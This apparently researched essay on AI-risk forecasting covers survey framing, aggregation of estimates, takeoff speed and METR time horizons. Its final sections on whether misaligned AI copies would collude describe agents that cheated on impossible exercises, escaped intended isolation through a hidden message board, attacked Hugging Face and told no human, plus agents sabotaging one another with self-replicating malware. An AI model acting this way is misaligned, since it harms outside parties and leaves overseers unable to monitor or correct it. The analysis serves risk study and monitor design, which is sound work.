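The scale on which people answer can matter more than the period or the outcome they are asked about. Alongside the 2022 tournament, its organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same group saw examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median estimates were one in 15 million for extinction from any cause and one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than in the first survey.

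The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the drop to anchoring, in which people who are unsure of an estimate stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In a well-known experiment, people gave higher guesses for the number of African countries in the United Nations after seeing a roulette wheel stop on a high number. In the extinction survey, the lightning example and the "1 in X" format both suggest lottery-sized odds. Percentages can push estimates up, because people mostly use them for things like elections and rain, where the answer lies between 1% and 99%, and few would think of typing 0.00001%. Neither version of the question is neutral, and at least one of the two answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

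The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot show which mattered more. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader expected the examples to have most of the effect, and another expected the odds format to lower the answers even with few examples. Someone suggested separating the two effects by showing one group very rare events as percentages and another group ordinary events as odds, such as a one-in-six chance of rolling a five.

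People can also overestimate a risk by trying to be modest. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and has to estimate the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. He thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is around one in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. He treated his ignorance as a reason to think the event fairly likely, but someone can know little about an event and still be nearly certain it won't happen, as in titotal's example of Vladimir Putin dying next year by slipping on a banana peel.

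Some accusations of overconfidence about extinction risks make the same mistake. titotal cites an argument that it "seems overly confident" to put the chance of someone deliberately steering an asteroid into the Earth this century below one in 10,000. But very few people want to kill everyone, a deflection mission would need the cooperation of dozens or hundreds of people, and hitting a planet is harder than missing it. Given these facts, a figure far below one in 10,000 looks reasonable.

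Even so, a tiny estimate is only as good as the reasoning behind it, because forecasters have no record of past catastrophes from misaligned AI like the one geologists have for eruptions. Suppose an argument implies a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is. Then the overall chance is about one in 1,000. A forecaster who gives a figure in the millionths needs to be extremely confident in the argument.

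The institute described a related problem in a post about its plans, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (XPT is its abbreviation for the 2022 tournament). People usually treat a very small probability as zero but greatly overestimate it when asked to think about it, so merely asking the question can raise the answer. The institute listed better ways of collecting low-probability forecasts among its next projects.

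#### Do experts respond in the same way?

The published comparison covers only members of the public, so the size of the effect among AI experts and superforecasters is unknown. An employee of the institute, commenting personally on its announcement, expected a smaller effect in both groups because most of the experts already had considered views about the risk and superforecasters are used to moving between odds and percentages. A commenter agreed, but pointed out that the effect could be much smaller than six orders of magnitude and still be large. If switching to odds lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude, their estimates would still change drastically.

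Skilled forecasters also seem to struggle with very small numbers, though the evidence is indirect. One member of the sceptical group worked through Carlsmith's questions and got a product about a hundred times smaller than the direct estimate they had given in the study. They said they had been "hedging up", partly because they disliked forecasting 0%. They then halved the direct estimate, from 0.2% to 0.1%, which was still far above the product. Another sceptic raised an estimate a hundredfold in two steps, from 0.000001% to 0.0001%, and wrote that the second step had "very little in the way of logic" behind it.

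The wording and scale of the question probably matter most for people who give low figures. Someone who has thought for years about a 25% estimate can restate it as one in four without changing their mind, whereas someone who thinks catastrophe is "possible, but extremely unlikely" might write 1%, 0.01% or one in a million, depending on the form of the question. Those answers differ by up to four orders of magnitude but may all express the same belief. This could explain some of the spread among the lowest conditional estimates, but probably not the gap between carefully considered estimates of 25% and 1%.

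### Combining the answers

A group's headline figure also depends on how someone combines its members' answers. The 11 sceptics in the 2023 study began with estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 that ran from 0.0000001% to 3%:

3%, 1.5%, 0.5%, 0.4%, 0.2%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.05%, 0.000001%, 0.0000001%

The mean of the 11 answers is 0.54% (one in 185), the median is 0.1% (one in 1,000), and the geometric mean, which averages the answers' orders of magnitude, is about 0.023% (about one in 4,400). The headline estimate therefore depends on which average a report uses.

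The choice matters much less for the concerned group, because its answers lie closer together, between 4% and 65%. It matters a lot for the gap between the groups:

| Way of combining first forecasts | Concerned | Sceptical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28.4% | 0.54% | about 50-fold |
| Median | 25% | 0.1% | 250-fold |
| Geometric mean | 21.8% | 0.023% | about 950-fold |

The two most worried sceptics account for three-quarters of their group's mean, and the two least worried barely affect it. That is reasonable if a policymaker thinks each of the 11 is equally likely to be right, because even a one-in-11 chance that the 3% estimate is correct adds a lot of risk. The median doesn't depend on how far the extreme answers are from the middle. The geometric mean gives a tenfold disagreement the same weight at any level, so it suits answers that differ by orders of magnitude, but a single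 answer of zero makes the whole result zero.

The geometric mean is very sensitive to mistakes. The sceptic with the lowest forecast later explained that it was a typing error and that they had meant one in a million, or 0.0001%. Correcting this entry leaves the mean and median unchanged, but raises the geometric mean from 0.023% to 0.043% and cuts the gap on that measure from about 950-fold to about 500-fold.

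Conditional estimates also depend on which average is used. For the 12 reviewers of Carlsmith's report, the median conditional estimate is about 26%, the mean is about 36%, and the geometric mean is below 8%. Without the lowest estimate, from an anonymous reviewer, the geometric mean is about 18%.

### The 2025 dispute over scenarios

In November 2025 the institute published results from LEAP, its expert panel on AI progress. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI capabilities by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, but people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. The average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

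A critic objected that the panel could not answer "slower than any of these". Experts who expected almost no progress had to choose the slow scenario, so its share mixes two different views, and its description may have anchored people to a faster pace. A co-author of the report, speaking personally, replied that the question asked for the scenario that matched best overall, which panellists could understand to cover slower and faster futures too. The co-author said the question was not meant to capture extreme possibilities, and that more scenarios would make the survey more tiring and the answers worse. Some panellists even thought the slow scenario had already happened. The co-author agreed that the report should have mentioned the "best matching" condition, and said the panel's surveys would include tests of how framing affects answers.

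The critic also objected to reporting the 23% as a probability, because the question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Suppose one expert is certain that 30% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and another thinks there is a 30% chance that the whole panel will choose it and otherwise nobody will. Both can answer 30%, but only the second is giving a probability that the rapid scenario will come about. The author at first defended reporting the answers as probabilities, because asking people to predict a group's later judgement is an established way to reward accuracy on questions with no clear-cut outcome. By early December the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the answers correctly, but they still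 can't be read as probabilities of the scenarios.

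## Sudden or gradual gains in capability

Experts who agree on every definition can still picture different situations when they imagine a misaligned deployment. Some picture an AI that is a little better than last year's systems, at a time when several companies have something similar and people have already seen such systems misbehave. Others picture an AI far ahead of every other system and unlike anything people have encountered. The difference depends largely on how fast they expect AI to gain capability, and that expectation affects their estimates of catastrophe given misalignment in three ways.

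Faster capability growth gives the misaligned system a larger lead. Suppose its developer is six months ahead of the closest rival. If capability doubles every year, the system is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, the system is 3.2 times as capable, and if it doubles every month, the system is 64 times as capable.

A fast pace also leaves less time for warning shots. Companies might spend years, or only a few weeks, using systems capable of a serious but recoverable accident before anyone builds one that could take control. Even if there were warnings, institutions might not act on them.

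The pace also affects how many comparable AI systems exist when the misaligned one acts. If growth is slow, there are many, and they might oppose it or join it. Aschenbrenner, who counted on rival systems to oppose a misaligned one, therefore made an exception for a sudden jump.

All of this bears mainly on the disempowerment premise, where the reviewers of Carlsmith's report differed most.

### What counts as sudden

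AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes definitions from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that takeoff will be slow, but he defined "slow" differently, as world output doubling over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

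In Christiano's slow takeoff, world output doubles in four years. That requires growth of 19% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown. At 3% growth a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Bostrom classes a takeoff that lasts a few years as moderate, so two people who both expect a slow takeoff can differ by decades on how long it will last.

People also often confuse a discontinuous jump with a fast but smooth rise. In a jump, AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability without passing through the levels in between, whereas a smooth rise passes through all of them, though perhaps quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares a fast, smooth rise to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but very steep. The post discusses a model that Tom Davidson built for Open Philanthropy, which starts from the computing power and algorithms needed to train AI. Davidson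 predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. His forecast contains no jump, but it would still leave governments very little time to respond.

### The arguments for and against a jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of the view that AI capability will jump suddenly. One of his main arguments comes from evolution. Chimpanzee and human brains are biologically very similar, and little evolutionary time separates them, but humans use intelligence in a completely different way. This suggests that AI may be missing an ingredient of intelligence, and that progress will be very rapid once an AI has it.

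Another argument for sudden gains is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and then uses its improved abilities to do so again. Bostrom describes the speed of progress as the effort and skill going into improving a system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. Once the system supplies most of the effort, each gain adds to the effort available for the next. Progress then accelerates sharply unless further improvements become harder at least as quickly as the effort grows.

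Christiano's main reply is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is excellent at it, and the mediocre one will already speed up research. An AI slightly less capable than the most powerful systems would also transform the economy and give its owners nearly the same military advantages. By the time the most powerful systems arrived, the world would already be very different and other powerful AIs would be in use.

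He also doubts the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution wasn't selecting them for science or technology, so it could leave large, easy gains in those abilities unrealized for a long time. AI companies compete to make their systems useful, so they would probably find such gains early and one at a time.

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the question online in September 2021, and *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes the exchange. Yudkowsky replied, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that progress can look smooth afterwards, when people know which measure to plot, without looking smooth to those living through it. He also rejects Christiano's economic test, which counts a takeoff as slow only if explosive growth happens. Yudkowsky expects the economy to grow at perhaps 5% a year until a misaligned AI kills everyone,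 which would not count as a slow takeoff under that test.

Christiano put the probability of a gradual takeoff at 70%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it at 30%, or 15% if judged by world output. Kokotajlo also gave a conditional estimate of 84% as a reviewer, compared with a median of 26% among all reviewers. One case is weak evidence, but we would expect this pattern if views about pace drive the estimate.

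The economy may be a poor guide to takeoff even if Christiano is right that technical progress will be gradual. The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and everything else, and points out that the AI part can grow for a long time before it noticeably affects the total. Suppose AI accounts for 0.01% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output grows by 3.1% in the first year, 3.9% in the second, 11% in the third and 78% in the fourth, and more than quintuples in the fifth. A finance ministry that watched only economic growth would see almost nothing unusual for the first two years. This scenario barely passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, because the first four-year doubling ends about two months before the first one-year doubling does.

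A sudden takeoff also has one possible advantage. Astral Codex Ten notes that a single developer who gets far ahead controls the process alone, and a careful one could do everything right without persuading governments or competitors. In a gradual takeoff, many developers have powerful systems, and some of them will be careless. Expecting a jump therefore raises the conditional estimate only if people also expect the leading developer to get things wrong, which is already the case if it has deployed a misaligned AI.

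### Counting the rounds of correction

An example with invented numbers shows how much the pace could matter. Suppose people can see that a deployed system is dangerous five capability doublings before it is beyond correction. Until then, they can repeatedly try to fix the problem, for example by retraining the system or passing a law to restrict it. Each attempt takes six months and has a 70% chance of failing.

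| Pace | Time available | Rounds | Chance that every round fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling every 12 months | 60 months | 10 | 3% |
| One doubling every 3.6 months | 18 months | 3 | 34% |
| 12 months for the first doubling, then half as long each time | 23 months | 3 | 34% |
| Jump | none | 0 | 100% |

Failure is 12 times as likely with 3.6-month doublings as with 12-month doublings, even though people are equally competent in both cases. Carlsmith's and the final superforecaster panel's estimates of disempowerment differed by a factor of eight, so disagreement about pace alone could produce that gap. Their published figures don't show whether it did.

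The third row shows the fast, smooth rise, and its result depends heavily on when the danger becomes visible. If people notice only three doublings before the end, 12-month doublings leave time for six rounds, and the chance of failing them all is 12%. In the accelerating case, the last three doublings take 3 months, 6 weeks and about 3 weeks. The total of just over five months is too short for even one round, so the outcome is the same as in a jump.

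The example also assumes that rounds fail independently, which may be wrong, because one cause could defeat every attempt, such as a system that hides its goals from every test people know how to run. Suppose there is a 20% chance that no correction can work, and that otherwise each round fails 62.5% of the time, which keeps the failure rate of a single round at 70%. The chance that every round fails is then 21% with ten rounds and 40% with three, so the 12-fold difference between the two paces shrinks to a factor of about two. Someone who thinks misalignment is basically undetectable should therefore care much less about pace than someone who thinks it is detectable but slow to fix.

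### Evidence on the pace

The doubling time in the example comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the human time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon of the best public models was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

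METR's estimates of the doubling time have fallen before, partly because its methods changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, after METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) redid the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make them 2.3 times longer or shorter.

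Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several possible trend lines on four other measures of capability and finds strong evidence of acceleration on three. The apparent cause is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

AI may already be speeding up its own development, as recursive self-improvement would require. In November 2026 METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),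 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR's estimate changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed scenarios of AI development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They all now think an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their various methods give dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. They put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. They say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but doubt that any would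 overturn the main conclusions. Lifland and his co-author Kokotajlo were among the four reviewers of Carlsmith's report with the highest conditional estimates.

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. He takes the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, and compares projections from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs on their internal work. For the same models, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the strongest models at the start of September, he projects 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. His comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released figures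 in the same detail, so it can't show whether METR is right about that company.

Some of this gap comes from the kind of task tested. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. The November update added tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

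### What time horizons don't show about takeoff

A steady doubling every 3.6 months is strong evidence against slow progress, at least on software tasks, but much weaker evidence about whether a jump lies ahead. Christiano can point to the smooth trend. Yudkowsky can reply that it looked smooth only after somebody found the right measure, and that a trend in today's systems does not rule out a sudden gain from some ingredient they lack.

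Despite their name, time horizons measure how difficult a task an AI can complete, not how long it can act by itself. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A system could improve quickly at programming without improving as quickly at persuasion or military planning, which matter more for taking control.

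No one knows which time horizon would mark an important threshold, either. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list this among the "huge weaknesses" of their original method, which used time horizons to predict when AI could fully automate a company's programming. They were unsure that any finite horizon corresponds to that point. The correction example has the same problem, since nobody has measured how many doublings separate a visible danger from one that can no longer be corrected.

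Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that anyone can measure the size of an advance in AI. Each degree on a thermometer marks the same increase in temperature, but AI benchmarks have no such equal units. A better score usually means a better model without showing how much better it is. Going from no success to occasional success at scientific breakthroughs would change the world, while going from occasional to frequent success might matter much less. If Lewis is right, whether an advance counts as a jump depends partly on the measure chosen. It is therefore safer to ask experts how many months people would have to respond, which doesn't depend on that choice.

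Measures of the best public models are also of little use for estimating the misaligned system's lead over other models. Companies have stronger unreleased models, and a doubling time for the best models doesn't measure how far behind the others are.

### Danger per month and danger per step

In the correction example, extra time can only help. In the model that the economist Li Gan uses in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), extra time also has a drawback, because a dangerous system that stays in use longer has more chances to do harm. Gan built the model to find out whether a regulator could promise both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay.

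Gan separates two kinds of danger, a distinction he takes from Bostrom. State hazard comes from keeping a model of some capability in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of building a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. He compares them to climbing a mountain, where each day spent high up is dangerous and so is each stretch of the climb. In symbols, the danger at any moment is:

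hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. h is the state hazard per month at that capability, k is the step hazard per unit of progress, and speed is progress per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and raising it by about 0.69 halves the hazard.

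Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, or about an 11% chance. For his main scenario, Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% probability of catastrophe over a full-speed takeoff of 18 months, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39. He assumes half of this is state hazard and half is step hazard.

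In this model, if developers spend twice as long at every level of capability without learning more about safety, the state half doubles and the step half stays the same. The total rises to 2.08, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to 87.5%. A slower takeoff is safer only if people use the extra time to learn enough about making AI safe to outweigh the longer exposure.

Gan's central scenario assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and a 12-month pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. But he chose the 8.3% to produce the 40%, which is another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the result isn't independent evidence that pausing works. If safety research were half as productive and the full-speed risk were still 75%, the same pause would leave a risk of about 57%. Nobody has measured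 how productive safety research is in these terms.

Capability rises without a sudden jump in this scenario, but most of the danger still comes near the end. AI speeds up AI research, so the best model moves through the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, which contain three-quarters of the total hazard. The monthly hazard is only 0.0047 when the takeoff begins but 1.20 when it finishes, about 250 times as high. A government that judged the danger by the first year would greatly underestimate it.

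Gan's 75% figure includes the chance that the AI turns out to be aligned. He treats the danger as coming from misalignment, so the estimate given misaligned deployment must be at least 75%. He doesn't defend the figure as a forecast, and he cites lower ones: a 25% estimate by Samotsvety Forecasting for misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10%. When he reran the scenario at 25%, 10% and 5%, adjusting the cap on monthly risk to match, his results about which promises a regulator could keep did not change. The model is therefore useful for working out how pace and safety research combine, but it can't be used to determine which starting estimate is right.

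### The dates 2045 and 2450

Expectations about pace can differ by centuries. In their 2023 study of disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues asked in which year, if ever, AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptical group's was 2450.

Both groups think AI will very probably be able to do most mental work by 2100, but the median sceptic expects it to take centuries more for AI to hold most of the power. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. More generally, the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened when humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the continents and many large mammals died out.

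Comparing the groups' answers for different periods gives a rough idea of how much of the gap is about timing. For the study's six bad outcomes combined, the concerned group's estimate was 4.6 times the sceptics' for 2100 but only 1.3 times as high over the next thousand years. Measured in orders of magnitude, the gap is about four-fifths smaller over the longer period. This result can't be applied to the 170-fold gap on existential catastrophe, because the six outcomes include very low well-being and the study has no thousand-year estimate for existential catastrophe alone. Not all participants regarded AI displacing humans as a bad outcome, so those who expected it early did not necessarily estimate a high risk.

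Estimates that assume a misaligned AI has been deployed leave out the wait for powerful AI, but the sceptics still expect centuries to follow deployment. If they are right, people would have hundreds of rounds of correction, and a low conditional estimate would be reasonable unless the rounds all fail for the same reason. If the concerned group is right, people may have only a few rounds.

Participants gave these dates in 2023. The AI Futures Project now gives even or near-even odds that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is much sooner than many people expected, but the sceptics had already accepted that AI would probably do most mental work by 2100. Their 2450 date depends on what happens afterwards in factories, armies and governments, which METR's software tasks don't measure.

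## Whether misaligned systems would act together

Aschenbrenner relied on other AI systems to keep a misaligned one in check, and Carlsmith replied that those systems might be misaligned too. If they are, much depends on whether they act separately or together. People can shut down ten misbehaving copies of a system while the other 990 keep working normally, but they may be unable to shut down all 1,000 at once, especially if they use the same system to watch for trouble. Two experts who agree on how often AI systems go wrong can therefore give very different estimates of catastrophe given misalignment if they disagree about whether those systems would act together.

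Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI system, each with a 1% chance of being misaligned, and a catastrophe is possible only if at least half of them are misaligned at once. If the chances are independent, one copy's misalignment has no bearing on the others. The probability that exactly 500 are misaligned is the number of ways to pick 500 copies out of 1,000, multiplied by the probability of each way:

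(2.7 × 10^299) × 0.01^500 × 0.99^500 ≈ 2 × 10^−703

Including the cases with more than 500 adds only about 1% to this, so for practical purposes it will never happen.

If all the copies instead have the same weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, the 1% is the chance that a flaw in the weights makes every copy misaligned. The chance that at least half are misaligned is then also 1%.

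| | Independent chances | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of misaligned copies | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one is misaligned | 99.996% | 1% |
| Chance that at least half are misaligned | about 10^−703 | 1% |
| Chance that at least half are misaligned, if at least one is | about 10^−703 | 100% |

The average is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which one we are in. The last row matters most for the conditional estimate, which assumes that at least one misaligned system is in use. A shared flaw makes having any misaligned system in use about 100 times rarer, but far more dangerous when it happens.

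Few people are certain which case applies. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that any flaw is shared should put the chance of at least 500 misaligned copies at 10% × 1%, or one in 1,000. The independent case adds almost nothing to this estimate, even though this person considers it much more likely.

### Flaws, goals and coordination

Copies of a model can share a flaw without sharing a goal. Suppose training has led every copy to break rules when that helps it finish its task. A copy that manages a warehouse and a copy that trades shares would then have the same flaw but different goals, and might get in each other's way. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a similar result from an Anthropic experiment. The company gave agents running on its Claude models conflicting goals, such as translating the same code into different programming languages.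 The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

Even goals that sound identical can conflict. Two AI systems that each want control of the same data centre, for example, might have opposing interests.

Systems can also share a goal but have no way to act on it together. A thousand copies might all aim to escape human control, but if they can't communicate, none can predict when the others will act, and a copy that acts too early alerts the humans. Systems with different goals can still coordinate if their interests overlap, as companies do when they fix prices.

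Whether misaligned copies act together depends on at least three probabilities: that they share the flaw, that it gives them a common aim, and that they can coordinate on it. Multiplying estimates of 90%, 80% and 80% gives 58%, while multiplying 50%, 10% and 10% gives 0.5%, more than 100 times lower.

### Arguments that they would coordinate

Identical copies of a model have an advantage over human conspirators because each can predict what the others will do by working out what it would do in their place. They might therefore settle on the same plan without exchanging messages. Different models may also have similar flaws, because companies tend to reuse their own training methods and data, and rival companies train on much of the same text.

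Misaligned systems with nothing else in common could cooperate because they share an interest in avoiding correction. Suppose two systems each want to control everything, and humans will switch both off unless they cooperate. If they cooperate, they win and then toss a coin for control. Each system values its own control at 1 and every other outcome at 0, so cooperation is worth 0.5 to it and being switched off is worth 0. Cooperation would stop being worthwhile only if each system considered the other's victory as bad as its own was good, and few pairs of goals are that directly opposed.

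AI systems might also be better than people at making binding deals, because one system might be able to inspect another's code or ask for a mathematical proof that it will keep an agreement. Human conspirators can't check each other's intentions this way, which is one of the main reasons conspiracies fail. Nobody knows whether AI systems as complicated as today's could do it reliably.

### Arguments that they would not

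A coalition between systems with different goals is inherently weak because the stronger partner has little reason to share once humans are out of the way, and the weaker one can foresee this. The weaker system might do better by siding with the humans, if they could make an offer it believed. Settling the split by coin toss avoids this problem only if the loser can trust the winner to honour the result.

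An AI may also gain more from existing laws and markets than from a fight. A system that earns money by running a business depends on customers, courts and electricity suppliers, and a conflict would put them all at risk. This argument is strongest for systems with modest aims in a world where nobody can win quickly. It is weaker for a system that expects to win easily, or expects its developers to retrain it before it can use its earnings.

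Any conspirator might also report the others. If a plan needs 500 participants and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. But this calculation, like the one about misalignment, assumes independence. If the participants are copies that all tend to make the same choice, they may all keep quiet, and the chance of secrecy could be as high as 99%. Having a second AI monitor the first is therefore much more useful if the two are unlikely to fail in the same way. Anderson recommends monitoring with a different model, ideally from a different family.

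### Drexler's case for preventing collusion

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that developers can prevent AI systems from colluding by how they organise them, even if they can't trust any single one. Suppose one model drafts a plan, several models with different training compete to find faults in it, and a person makes the decision. A deceptive plan gets through only if no critic exposes it. Developers can make that less likely by adding critics, limiting what the models can send to one another, and using fixed models that answer each question with no memory of earlier ones. Drexler thinks developers would want most of these features anyway, because competing proposals and independent criticism improve the answers. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which restates the argument, he concludes that people can use very capable AI safely without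 a breakthrough in alignment.

Critics reply that systems much more intelligent than their designers could find ways to cooperate that nobody thought to block. If 20 such systems would all gain by working together, incentives designed to make them betray one another may not be enough to stop them. Critics also doubt that anyone knows how to stop copies of the same system from colluding. Designers could treat a thousand copies as one source of advice, or rerun a copy from a saved state to see whether its answers change. But people would have to plan these measures in advance, and companies make much of their money from models that work on the open internet, where it is hard to limit communication.

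Drexler's argument is about what careful developers can do, but a conditional estimate depends on what developers actually do, and whoever deployed the misaligned system may not have taken his advice. Someone who accepts his whole argument could still give a high estimate because they expect companies to run many copies of one model with loose controls. Someone who rejects it for superintelligent systems could still give a low estimate because they expect systems weak enough for his measures to work.

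### The attack of July 2026

An accident at OpenAI has since provided evidence about how readily AI agents cooperate. In July 2026, the company launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and intended to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation of the accident by outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research.

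Many of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another on an internal system. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. The attacking agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task, but one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

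About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, which seems to have helped them cooperate. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July without noticing it, and two days later agents set up two new ones within about five hours of each other. The agent that started the second didn't know about the first. Agents also understood terse messages that seemed to lack essential context, perhaps because the sender and the reader were the same model working on similar problems.

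Within days, the agents had conventions for assigning work, claiming shared files and vetoing risky plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began signing their messages cryptographically. A signature proves who sent a message but not that the sender will keep a promise, so this falls well short of a binding deal. The conventions also often failed. For example, one agent invited vetoes on a risky step but went ahead after about 40 seconds.

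Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own exercise, so that others could learn from the result. Many of them had reason to think they would fail anyway, so they gave up little by doing so. Other agents also sometimes put considerable pressure on them to volunteer.

The incident can be compared with Drexler's list of conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | July 2026 |
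|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | About 1,200 |
| Plan survives defectors | One defector can ruin it | At least one agent refused to take part, and the attack continued |
| Similar participants | Diverse participants | About 95% copies of one model |
| Free communication | Limited communication | OpenAI intended isolation, but agents found a channel |
| Repeated decisions, visible actions | One-off decisions, hidden actions | Many agents ran for days and posted their results |
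| Everyone knows all this | Little shared knowledge | Agents could read the same board |

The number of participants was the only factor that should have made collusion harder. The attack therefore does not test the arrangement Drexler recommends, but it shows that a developer can fail to limit communication despite intending to.

#### Silence and motives

None of the agents told a human what was happening. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered it. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so is about one in 170,000. So either the individual chance was far below 1%, or the agents' choices were strongly correlated. Some saw no easy way to contact anybody, and some treated the message board as the authority to report to. Anderson points out that agents also tended to find the board because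 they were already trying to cheat. They may therefore have been less likely than others to object.

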